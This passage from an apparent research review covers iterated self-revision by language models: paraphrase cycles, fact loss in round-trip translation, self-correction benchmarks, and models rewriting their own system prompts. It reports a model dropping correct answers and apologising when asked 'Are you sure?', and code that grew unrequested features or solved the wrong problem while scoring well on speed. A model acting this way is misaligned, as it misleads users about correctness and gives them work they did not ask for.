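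Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. The model is instructed to change the wording, and the most likely alternative is often the wording it has just replaced. To test this, the researchers also showed the model the version before the current one and required the new version to differ from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step cycle, as expected under this explanation. They also found two-step cycles in other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth.

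The cycles persisted even when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round. They also persisted when the researchers alternated between four models, which suggests that different models share some preferences about wording. Higher temperatures, which make the sampling more random, loosened the cycles but eventually produced nonsense.

The method favoured repetition because the model generated ten paraphrases in each round and the loop kept the most probable one. Picking one at random weakened the cycles. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini looks more settled here than in the 500-round runs, where each round took a single random sample. The two studies also count repetition differently. Wang and colleagues measured resemblance, whereas Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by even a single character.

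### Iterated learning

A theory of how human languages change offers a deeper reason to expect convergence. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyse a row of learners. Each learner hears some utterances from the previous one, infers which language produced them, and then speaks to the next. The learners all have the same prior, P(h), which expresses how readily they would adopt each language h before hearing anything. On hearing data d, they update it by Bayes' rule:

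P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Each learner then picks a language at random using these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a late learner picks language h approaches P(h), whatever the first learner heard.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the chance of each language already equals its prior. The next learner then hears data d with probability P(d), and adopts language h with probability

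Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself. The chain approaches it from any starting point, provided that it can reach every language from every other and doesn't move between them in a fixed rhythm.

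For a numerical example, let there be two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner hears one utterance, which points to the speaker's actual language 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a speaker of B has a 28% chance of being followed by a speaker of A, and a speaker of A has a 12% chance of being followed by a speaker of B. If p(t) is the probability that learner t speaks A, then

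p(t+1) = 0.28 + 0.60 · p(t)

which settles at 0.28/0.40 = 0.7, the prior. If the first learner speaks B, the probability of A rises to 0.28, 0.45 and 0.55 over the next three learners. Clearer utterances slow this down without changing the end point. When they are right 99% of the time, the share that carries over rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and ten learners later the probability of A is still only 27%. Perez and colleagues' results have a similar shape, since the instruction that tied each output most closely to its input had the weakest attractors.

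The theorem concerns probabilities across many chains. The learners in any single chain never stop switching between A and B. GPT-4o-mini's sampled chains keep repeating a core of sentences while steadily adding a few new ones, which is closer to this kind of settling than to a text that no longer changes.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language. In the example, everyone would adopt whichever language the utterance pointed to, and A would settle at 50% despite its prior of 70%. But if A's prior were 95%, a single utterance could never convince anyone of B, and every learner would end up speaking A. A loop that settles can therefore erase a mild bias or amplify a strong one. Greedy decoding is loosely similar, because it always takes the most likely next word.

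Only part of the theory carries over to language models. The models in a chain can be identical, which satisfies the requirement of a shared prior, but nobody has shown that they rewrite text by inferring a hypothesis and sampling from their updated beliefs. Perez and colleagues avoided describing their attractors as priors partly for this reason. The task can also differ, because "make it more persuasive" asks for a change in one direction, whereas the learners in the theory try to reproduce what they heard.

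A loop therefore doesn't necessarily end with what the model would have written with no input. The safest part of the theory to keep seems to be that a small pull repeated in every round can outweigh a starting text that enters the loop only once.

### What a text can lose before it settles

A settled text can be a bad copy of the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B translated one news story through Thai. The original was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By round 10 the story was about a bus that had been fined, and by round 50 the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. By round 100 the story included an explosion, and the compensation went to a small car.

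The researchers measured such losses by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each version into small factual claims and check them against the original. In their most complicated chains, two models shared the work and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German. The factuality score, which runs from 0 to 1, had fallen to 0.054 by round 10 and was 0.04 at round 100. The score stayed almost flat from round 10 onwards, as the settling view predicts, but by then the text had almost no correct claims left.

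Losses were much smaller in other conditions. Chains through French, German or Dutch preserved far more than those through Thai. At a temperature close to zero, a chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy kept falling. Stricter instructions also helped. But when the models rephrased news stories in English, factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds. Mohamed and colleagues used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their figures probably overstate how quickly the best current models would lose facts.

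Newer models can still change what a text means, even when told to make only light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar corrections only. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved farther and in a common direction, into an area with no human essays, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits.

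One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". The argument now contradicted the conclusion, which was still that America was not ready.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested a single round of editing, so their results don't show where repeated editing would end. The expert feedback may also have encouraged changes beyond grammar. But many different drafts moved in a common direction, as they would in the first step towards an attractor. This also suggests that much of the damage could happen in the first round, which was also when GPT-5.5 made by far its largest edits to the abstracts. Even if later edits change almost nothing, the author may already have lost something in that round.

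Images can drift even when the instruction is to change nothing. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025) discusses a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT 101 times for an exact replica of a picture of Dwayne Johnson. The portrait gradually turned into what the post calls "modernism". This is one anecdote, with no measurements or repeated runs. The drift probably happens because an image generator draws a new picture instead of copying the pixels, and any small error becomes part of the picture it draws from next.

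### A loop that does not settle

Tacheny compared a loop that should settle with one that should not. Both ran for 50 rounds on the same small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." Only the instruction differed. In the first loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its exact meaning. In the second, it had to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

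| Measure (1 = same meaning) | Rewrite | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous version | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable groups of similar versions | yes | none |

Tacheny calls the first regime contractive and the second exploratory. In the rewriting loop, only the general topic settled. The sentence grew from 11 words to 27, and "generations" became "time zones". The original claim that music has the power to connect people became a historical claim that it had been "a unifying force for centuries". The similarity score stayed near 0.75 throughout, so a stable score does not show that a text's length or claims have stopped changing.

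The second loop is a counterexample to the idea that every loop ends in a stable text or a short cycle. Unlike in paraphrasing, the model has no clear way back to the earlier version, even though negating a sentence twice should restore it. Each summary discards some detail, and each abstract negation adds new ideas.

Tacheny describes the second loop's movement as "unbounded", but the cosine distance between embeddings can't exceed 2, and even two unrelated texts are usually well short of that. A loop can reach texts unrelated to its starting point within a few rounds, after which the distance has little room to grow. Here "unbounded" can mean only that the text never stays in one region.

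Such a loop might still settle in the statistical sense of the iterated-learning theorem. Each sentence could be unlike the last while the mixture of topics, lengths and tones across many runs stayed the same from round to round. One run of 50 rounds from a single starting sentence isn't enough to tell whether the mixture is stable or keeps changing. To find out, someone could run the loop from hundreds of different sentences and compare the outputs of round 50, as a group, with those of round 25.

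## The view that the result depends on the feedback

The third view is that repetition itself is neutral, so another round helps if the model gets useful information about its last output and otherwise does little good. Willison gives the basic reason in a comment on Woolf's coding experiment. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so "write better code" is effectively a request to improve some code it has been given, and it hardly matters that the same model wrote it.

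On this view, ten rounds are ten separate edits, and each can succeed only as far as the model can tell what is wrong. The model can learn this from a failed test or a reader's complaint, but it has to guess when it is only asked for something better. Willison's point about authorship is a little too strong, since Khullar and colleagues found that models judge work more generously when it appears in their own earlier turns, but the rest of the argument can hold without it.

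### Self-Refine and its critics

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it, and rewrite it using the criticism, repeating the last two steps up to four times. Each rewrite could draw on the task and all the earlier answers and comments, as under the append rule. The prompts included examples of criticism that named a problem and proposed a fix. For instance, the criticism of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one was that the loop is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would be faster.

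The gains varied greatly between tasks. When GPT-4 had to fit 20 to 30 given words into a text, its score rose from 15% to 45%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its accuracy on school mathematics only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Mathematics scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong.

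More specific criticism also led to better results. When reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. The scores for speeding up code differed much less, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics and attributed 94% of them to bad criticism. In the other 6%, the model received good criticism but carried it out badly.

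Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, questioned whether such loops improve reasoning at all. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never got a chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help, for up to two rounds:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with the answer key |
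|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key can produce a large gain without any reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had kept its right answers and replaced each wrong one with a random untried option for up to two rounds, half of its wrong answers would have become right. Its accuracy would have reached about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

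Huang and colleagues also reran a task in which the model must fit given words into a text. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised the score from 44% to 67% in one setting, but the prompt they used for criticism explained the task more fully than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues made the first prompt clearer, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. This weakens the case for Self-Refine as a method, but it fits the feedback view well, because the useful information came from the people who wrote the prompts. The model did better when it had that information from the start.

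### "Are you sure?"

Feedback can also lower accuracy when it contains no information about the answer. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" After the first challenge, accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45%, and it stayed there over ten rounds. Every reply to the challenge began with an apology, even when the previous answer was right.

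When the researchers repeated the original question instead, only 44% of the replies began with an apology, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2%. "Are you sure?" probably works as a hint that the answer is wrong, even though the person asking may not know whether it is.

The rise is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the feedback view, because a repeated question gives the model no new information. Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain it either, since a majority vote among separate answers reached only about 66%. The wording of a request can therefore change the result even when the request adds no information.

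### When another round raises accuracy

The recurrence from the first section can show when revision should help. Let p(t) be the share of right answers after round t, f the chance that a round fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

p(t+1) = (1 − b)·p(t) + f·(1 − p(t)) = f + (1 − f − b)·p(t)

which settles at f/(f + b), as long as f and b stay constant and are not both 0 or both 1. Revision raises accuracy if the model starts below this value and lowers it if the model starts above. An answer key that protects every right answer makes b zero, so accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as f is above zero.

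The formula also shows how a loop can help a weak model and harm a strong one. With f = 0.2 and b = 0.1, accuracy settles at 67%, so a model that starts at 40% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse.

### Newer models

The claim that models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had a range of models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, revise their answers once without outside feedback. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask the model to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Checking a solution to these problems is easier than finding one. One revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Haiku's accuracy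 fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

Stav and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which makes it possible to estimate f and b. The figures for Mistral Large show how much they depend on the task:

| | Satisfiability | Multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 34.6% | 27.8% |
| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 50% | 12% |
| Right answers broken (b) | 6% | 35% |
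| Accuracy after one revision | 65.0% | 26.5% |
| Settling value, f/(f + b) | 89% | 25% |

The last row is an extrapolation. The errors that survive one revision are probably harder to fix, so f would fall in later rounds. Still, the same model gains from revision on one task and loses slightly on the other, which neither the amplification view nor the settling view would predict by itself.

The satisfiability results also suggest that useful feedback need not come from outside the model. The formula is part of the question, so the model can test its answer against it. Without such a check, a model may just replace one answer with another. In the word-association game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

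Stav and colleagues chose tasks because they thought revision might work on them, so their results don't show how much of the change since 2023 comes from better models and how much from easier checking. Greater ability may not help much with self-correction anyway. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model's errors are deeper, which would lower f.

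On open-ended work, models still depend heavily on guidance. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if it met every one. In one condition, the models had five rounds to improve their answers without guidance. In another, the researchers told them after each round which items they had failed.

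| Model | Round 1 | Round 5, no guidance | Round 5, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Across all 34 models, unguided revision changed the pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 points. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they handled that half well but still struggled with the other.

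These figures exaggerate how bad models are at finding their own mistakes. The feedback and the score came from the same checklist, so a model without it had to guess what the graders wanted. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without telling it which items it had failed. Its pass rate in round 5 was 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist. Knowing the requirements accounts for about 70% of the difference between guided and unguided revision. Someone who asks for a "better" essay often hasn't worked out such a list, and the model can't recover it by rereading the essay.

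Outside feedback can also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) examines loops in which a model corrects its code using automatically generated tests. Unreliable tests led the model to change code that already worked, and each such change could break it. *ExeCRE* proposes estimating the reliability of the code the tests come from and discarding tests from any code that scores below 0.95. With this filter, accuracy did not fall in the early rounds.

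### The twelve-round study

Javaji and colleagues compared vague and specific instructions over a longer run. They took 50 problems from each of three benchmarks, covering scientific ideas, data-science code and olympiad-level mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each answered every problem and then revised the answer eleven times.

There were three vague instructions, which told the model to "improve", "make better" or "refine" its answer. The specific instructions came in pairs:

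- Ideas: make the idea more novel, or more practical.
- Code: make it run faster, or make it more readable.
- Mathematics: explain each step in more detail, or find a different method.

When the models were told to make ideas more novel, Claude's texts ended at an average distance of 0.734 from the first version and Llama's at 0.384. But Llama's texts grew to over 16 times their original length, compared with 4.21 times for Claude's. In the last round, 84% of Claude's two- and three-word phrases had not appeared in earlier rounds, compared with 8% of Llama's. Llama's added text was mostly repetition, so growth in length was a poor sign of new content.

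One of Claude's ideas began as a swarm of small sensors that would map ocean currents. By round 3 it involved quantum-entangled organisms that sense the past and future, and by round 12 it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Over the first three rounds, a Gemini model raised its rating of the idea's originality from 6 to 9 out of 10 and lowered its feasibility rating from 5 to 1. The originality rating then stayed at 9. When the instruction was to be practical, Claude's ideas instead reached near-perfect ratings for feasibility and clarity by round 8. The ideas drifted in the direction set by the instruction, as the feedback view predicts.

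The code results fit the view less well. Pass rates on unit tests, which run the code and check its output, started as high as 90% for Claude and often fell to near zero by round 4. This happened even with specific instructions. The 90% comes from runs in which Claude was then told to make the code faster, and in those runs Gemini's rating of how well the code's complexity suited the problem fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10. Under the vague instructions, Claude's code grew to between 24 and 44 times its original length.

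The study's main weakness is that after round 1 the model no longer saw the original task, only its last output and the instruction to improve it. Javaji and colleagues chose this replace loop to find out whether a model could stay on track without reminders. But the unit tests still checked for the original requirements. For example, if a task asks for a sorted table in a variable called "result", a later round might rename the variable or wrap the code in a function. Either change could be a reasonable improvement but would make the code fail the test.

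The pass rates therefore fell partly because the code was damaged and partly because the model no longer had the specification. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a second group of runs in which the model saw the task every round. Huang and colleagues repeated the question each round, and GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell by only 6.5 points over two rounds. Their task was different, so this is only weak evidence that leaving out the specification made the collapse worse.

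Not every program collapsed. In one published example, the code passed its tests in ten of the twelve rounds. An undefined name broke it in round 5 and an unclosed text string broke it in round 6, but it worked again in round 7. The code did not stay simple, though, and the rating for how well its complexity suited the problem fell from 7 to 1.

In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy across all the instructions rose from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama. Asking for more detail worked best by far, with final accuracies of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama, while asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%. The loss of the task may have mattered less here because a worked solution usually restates much of the problem.

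Llama's result is questionable because this small model solved almost none of these problems at first, yet ended ahead of Claude without seeing the problems again. Lenient grading of long, detailed solutions may explain this, since a Gemini model graded all twelve attempts at once, with the correct answer in its input. A stricter check needs to confirm the accuracy gains before they count as strong evidence that elaboration uncovers correct answers.

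On one problem, Claude was told to improve its solution, but nothing in the loop indicated when an answer was worth keeping. Claude answered correctly in rounds 3 to 6, then returned to a wrong answer and kept it until the end.

It is also unclear whether the vague instructions implied criticism. The study's main text words them as "This code can be better", but the appendix has "This code is good". Given the "Are you sure?" results, a hint of criticism could affect how much a model changes its output.

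### "Write better code"

In *write better code*, the dialogue rule kept the original task visible to the model. The task was to take a million random integers and find the difference between the smallest and largest whose digits add up to 30. Woolf ran it in two conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, every follow-up was "write better code". In the other, a system prompt defined "fully optimized", and Woolf used the follow-ups to tell Claude that its code had fallen short and that Claude had been "fined $100".

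| Version | Speed with the vague request | Speed with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 59 |
| Follow-up 1 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Follow-up 2 | 5.1 | 65 |
| Follow-up 3 | 4.1 | 100 |
| Follow-up 4 | 100 | 95 |

Before any repetition, detailed instructions produced code 59 times faster than the first answer to the vague request. The vague request took four follow-ups to overtake that, so here too the information was most useful at the start. But the vague request eventually produced a hundredfold gain over its first answer, just when Woolf thought the returns were diminishing. Repetition without feedback can still lead a model to use something it was already able to use but hadn't, in this case a tool that compiles Python into faster machine code.

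The faster code was also more complex. By the fourth vague follow-up, Claude was advertising "enterprise-level features" and had added performance logging and a decorated results table that nobody had requested. Its response to the second follow-up also contained errors that Woolf had to fix by hand before the code would run.

Detailed instructions kept the code shorter but led to a subtler bug. From the first follow-up, the program added up each number's hexadecimal (base-16) digits, so it was solving the wrong problem. The error remained until Woolf pointed it out in the fourth follow-up. The faulty program had been 100 times as fast as the baseline and the repaired one was 95 times as fast, so an evaluator that measured only speed would have kept the faulty one.

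Woolf never gave the model his timings, so the experiment did not test measured feedback. It also covered only one exercise, with one conversation per condition, on a model that is now old. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Woolf called Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than coding models from just months earlier. These newer models would probably make fewer of the same errors, but a request for "better" code would still not specify what to improve.

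### Whether variation survives repeated rewriting

Feedback can only select from what the model produces, so a loop also needs different versions to choose from. In some systems for discovering algorithms, a language model repeatedly changes a program, and the system runs each version and builds on the ones that score well. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed the scoring to see what the model's changes would do on their own.

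Their programs steered an agent around a grid, using a small language with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall". In each chain, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed a program 300 times in a row, and the loop accepted every valid change. The researchers combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. They counted the different programs and the different "skeletons" in each chain. A skeleton is a program's structure without its specific actions, directions and conditions, so swapping "left" for "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

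In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps, and the median was about 10. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs, like the two-step cycles in paraphrasing. For comparison, a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with new random code averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the small language allowed many more skeletons than the model usually produced. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the traditional method often changes a program's structure by design, while many of the prompts asked the model for only a small change.

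The instruction made a large difference. Over 30 repeated chains, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as the random method. A request for "a small mutation" produced 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. But a prompt's effect was hard to predict from its meaning, and prompts that looked alike sometimes gave very different results.

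The model also mattered. With the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301. Variation can therefore survive hundreds of rounds without any selection, though it did not in most of these chains. The ranking of models is tentative because each pairing of model and prompt had only one chain.

Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would get a model out of such a rut. *ShinkaEvolve* offers some evidence that it helps. This 2025 system is more likely to pick higher-scoring programs for the model to change next. On a circle-packing problem, this worked better than choosing at random and better than hill climbing, which builds only on improvements and stalled after quick early gains. Rejecting near-copies of earlier programs brought a further substantial gain, as one would expect if the model tends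 to repeat itself.

However, selection in every round may not be necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) describes two simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from the model and picks the best at the end. The other shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. Neither favours high-scoring programs along the way, yet both are competitive with more elaborate systems. Both still use an outside score to make the final choice, so the results are evidence against the need for selection in every round more than against the need for outside feedback.

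Strong selection also has a drawback when the score is only a proxy. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares several such methods on a genomics task and finds that sampling and selection reach about the same level. The more intensely a search optimised its proxy score, the worse its programs did on a separate benchmark.

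## Which properties keep growing when a model is asked for more

Only some properties of a text keep growing when a user keeps asking for more. In the longest experiments, texts and the lists inside them sometimes grew until an outside limit ended the run. The wording of stated values changed, but their content mostly stayed the same. Ratings levelled off, sometimes while the text was still changing in the way they were meant to measure. No published test shows whether persuasiveness, the quality the bicycle-lane writer wanted, keeps growing.

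| Property | Direction | Did it level off? | Longest run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of code | Up, as much as 49-fold | Often, perhaps at the output limit | 12 rounds | Javaji and colleagues |
| Length of system prompts | Up in three models, steady or down in three | Yes in GPT-4o, not clearly in GPT-5.1 | 101 rounds (GPT-4o), 20 (others) | Stroganov |
| Listed items | Up in Grok-4 | Not in two of three runs | 19 rounds | Stroganov |
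| Emotional intensity | Up in excerpts from two models | Unknown, as nobody scored it | 20 rounds | Stroganov |
| Extremity | Up in one published example | The rating did, the text did not | 12 rounds | Javaji and colleagues |
| Novelty | Stays high in Claude, collapses in Llama | Yes in Llama | 12 rounds | Javaji and colleagues |
| Persuasiveness | Unknown | Unknown | None with human readers | None |
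| Self-assigned score | Up | In some models | 10 rounds | Xu and colleagues |
| Stated values | Wording changes, a core remains | Yes | 101 rounds (GPT-4o) | Stroganov |

Most rows rest on a single study, and the one on emotional intensity rests on a handful of quotations.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Much of the evidence on long runs comes from Stroganov's study, in which six models rewrote their own system prompts. Each run started with an empty prompt and one of three instructions. One set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to make itself better, leaving it to decide what "better" meant. Each model did three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54.

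A model ended its run by calling a tool named "declare convergence". All three instructions told it that stopping was acceptable. Convergence in this study is therefore the model's own verdict that further changes would not help, whether or not the text had stopped changing. The table shows how many of the three runs ended this way:

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Share of all nine runs |
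|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11% |

Each cell covers three runs, so one different outcome would change it by a third. Most of the other runs reached the cap of 20 versions, so nobody knows how much longer they would have continued. Grok-4's three "better" runs ended after 18 or 19 versions, when they hit a limit on how much text the model's interface accepts.

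The two Claude models were also the most critical of their own drafts. Opus discarded 72% of what it wrote, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, and in several runs it wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" It also ran about 14 test conversations per version, while GPT-4o ran about three. But more testing did not always lead to stopping. In its "better" runs, Grok-4 reused earlier test questions 37 times to check that it hadn't lost previous gains, far more often than any other model, yet it never declared itself finished.

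### Length and lists

A model can keep revising without its output getting longer. In GPT-4o's 101-version run, the prompt grew only over about the first ten versions. It stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version.

GPT-5.1 is a better example of growth. When it tried to make itself happier, its prompt grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 over 20 versions. It kept nearly all the old text and added permissions to feel or do things, such as liking how it works or relaxing into its constraints. The task has no obvious end because the model can always find another feeling to permit.

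In one run with the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up shortening its output instead. Its six versions had 269, 371, 188, 73, 50 and 8 words. The last one read, in full, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Length has more room to grow than most properties, but it can still shrink when a model treats shorter as better.

Grok-4's "better" runs show how a list can grow. In one, a single 78-word sentence became a 212-word list of things to promote, such as sustainability, accessibility and privacy. In another, the last edit added only the words "health literacy" to one bullet point, and Grok-4 described the result as "a genuine step forward". Items like these are easy to add and hard to argue against. The third run was less regular, and its prompt rose and fell in length between 180 and 454 words.

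This kind of growth can look like settling. Stroganov compared neighbouring versions by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a prompt has n distinct words and the next version adds exactly one, then

similarity = n / (n + 1)

The similarity is 0.98 when n is 50 and 0.995 when n is 200. It approaches 1 even though the prompt gains a word every time, which is growth with s = 1 in the recurrence from the first section. In two of Grok-4's three "better" runs, the similarity reached 0.95 to 1.00 by the tenth version.

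Other measures of change can also miss slow growth. Wu and colleagues counted a text as settled if two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of its characters and less than 3% of its word count. Adding "health literacy" to a 200-word prompt would probably fall below both limits. To rule out slow growth, researchers have to check total length over many rounds as well as the size of each change.

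Javaji and colleagues capped each response at 10,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When they told Claude to make its code better, the code reached 49 times its original length in round 7 and then stayed between 43 and 48 times. The cap may have caused this plateau. It may also have cut off some programs before the end, which would make them fail their tests. But when the instruction was to "improve" the code, its length peaked at 32 times the original in round 6 and ended at 24 times, so code can also stop growing well below the greatest length seen.

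People lengthen their requests in a similar way. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) analysed the successive prompts that people wrote for the image generator Midjourney. The prompts got longer, then levelled off within about ten attempts, but the share of "magic words", stock phrases meant to improve the picture, was still rising at the end. This is another case where a text's length can level off before its style does, although it isn't evidence about models on their own because a person saw every picture before writing the next prompt.

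### Emotional intensity and the "make it more" trend

Intensity can grow even when length doesn't. In one of its attempts to make itself happier, GPT-4o wrote in an early version that as an AI it doesn't experience emotions in the human sense. By the tenth version it embraced "heightened playfulness and joy", and it ended with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". GPT-4o's final prompts under this instruction were only 85 to 147 words long. One of GPT-5.1's prompts escalated within a single sentence, allowing the model to be "not only quietly glad, but genuinely glad and free".

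A model can run out of stronger words, however. When GPT-4o moved from version 49 to version 50 in its longest run, it kept the same eight sections and changed their labels. "Enhanced" became "Unbounded", "Adaptive" became "Dynamic" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". Few words are stronger than "unbounded", and version 101 still included "Unbounded Empathy". That suggests the labels had stopped getting stronger, but Stroganov didn't score their intensity, and comparing versions 50 and 101 doesn't show what happened in between.

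Other factors besides the request for more also influence where such a loop goes. Grok-4 received the same instruction to become happier and settled on calm phrases such as "serene joy". Without any request for more, the output can even become less extreme, as in the telephone-game chains of Perez and colleagues, where toxicity scores clustered near zero.

The best-known examples of escalation are pictures. In late November 2023, users of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E began posting series of images under the name "make it more". BGR's *ChatGPT 'Make It More' Trend Goes Viral* quotes a post by Justine Moore, who described generating an image and "then keep asking for it to be MORE". Her example was a bowl of ramen that looked spicier in each picture. Others asked for the cutest possible dog. Fear's *AI art gets even more bizarre in viral 'make it more' trend* reports that people kept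 going until the subject was unrecognizable. Complex's *People Are Using AI to Generate Bizarre Images of Angry Croissants* (2023) remarked that taking things to the extreme seemed to mean putting them in space.

If pictures of a croissant and a goose both end up set in space, these series are closer to converging on an attractor than to drifting without limit, as they appear to. Perhaps at some point a croissant can't be drawn any angrier, and a bigger setting is the only kind of "more" left.

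The trend shows what escalation can look like, but it can't establish a general law. People shared the series that amused them, so a series that stalled at the third picture was unlikely to spread. No one counted the failures, repeated the runs or measured how spicy the ramen looked. The user also asked for more in every round, so the pictures don't show what an image generator would do without that request.

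### Novelty and the limits of a rating scale

A rating from 1 to 10, like the toxicity score in the first section, can stop rising because it has reached the maximum while the text keeps changing.

Claude's idea about ocean sensors shows that an idea can change a lot while its ratings stay the same. Its originality score stayed at 9 from round 3 onwards, but in round 4 the organisms were editing the ocean's past and resurrecting extinct species. In round 6 the ocean was "liquefied nostalgia", in round 10 it was a deleted browser history, and in round 11 the universe was holding in a sneeze. The feasibility score was already at 1, the lowest possible, so it could not fall to reflect these changes either.

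The averages over all 50 ideas show the same pattern as this example. When Javaji and colleagues told Claude to make its ideas more novel, the average change in meaning between consecutive versions was 0.24 in round 2 and still 0.21 in round 12, the last round. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.16 to 0.03 over the same rounds.

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why the shape of a curve can mislead. Suppose a property z has no upper limit and rises by exactly 1 in each round. An evaluator can only report it as a probability p, using the standard conversion

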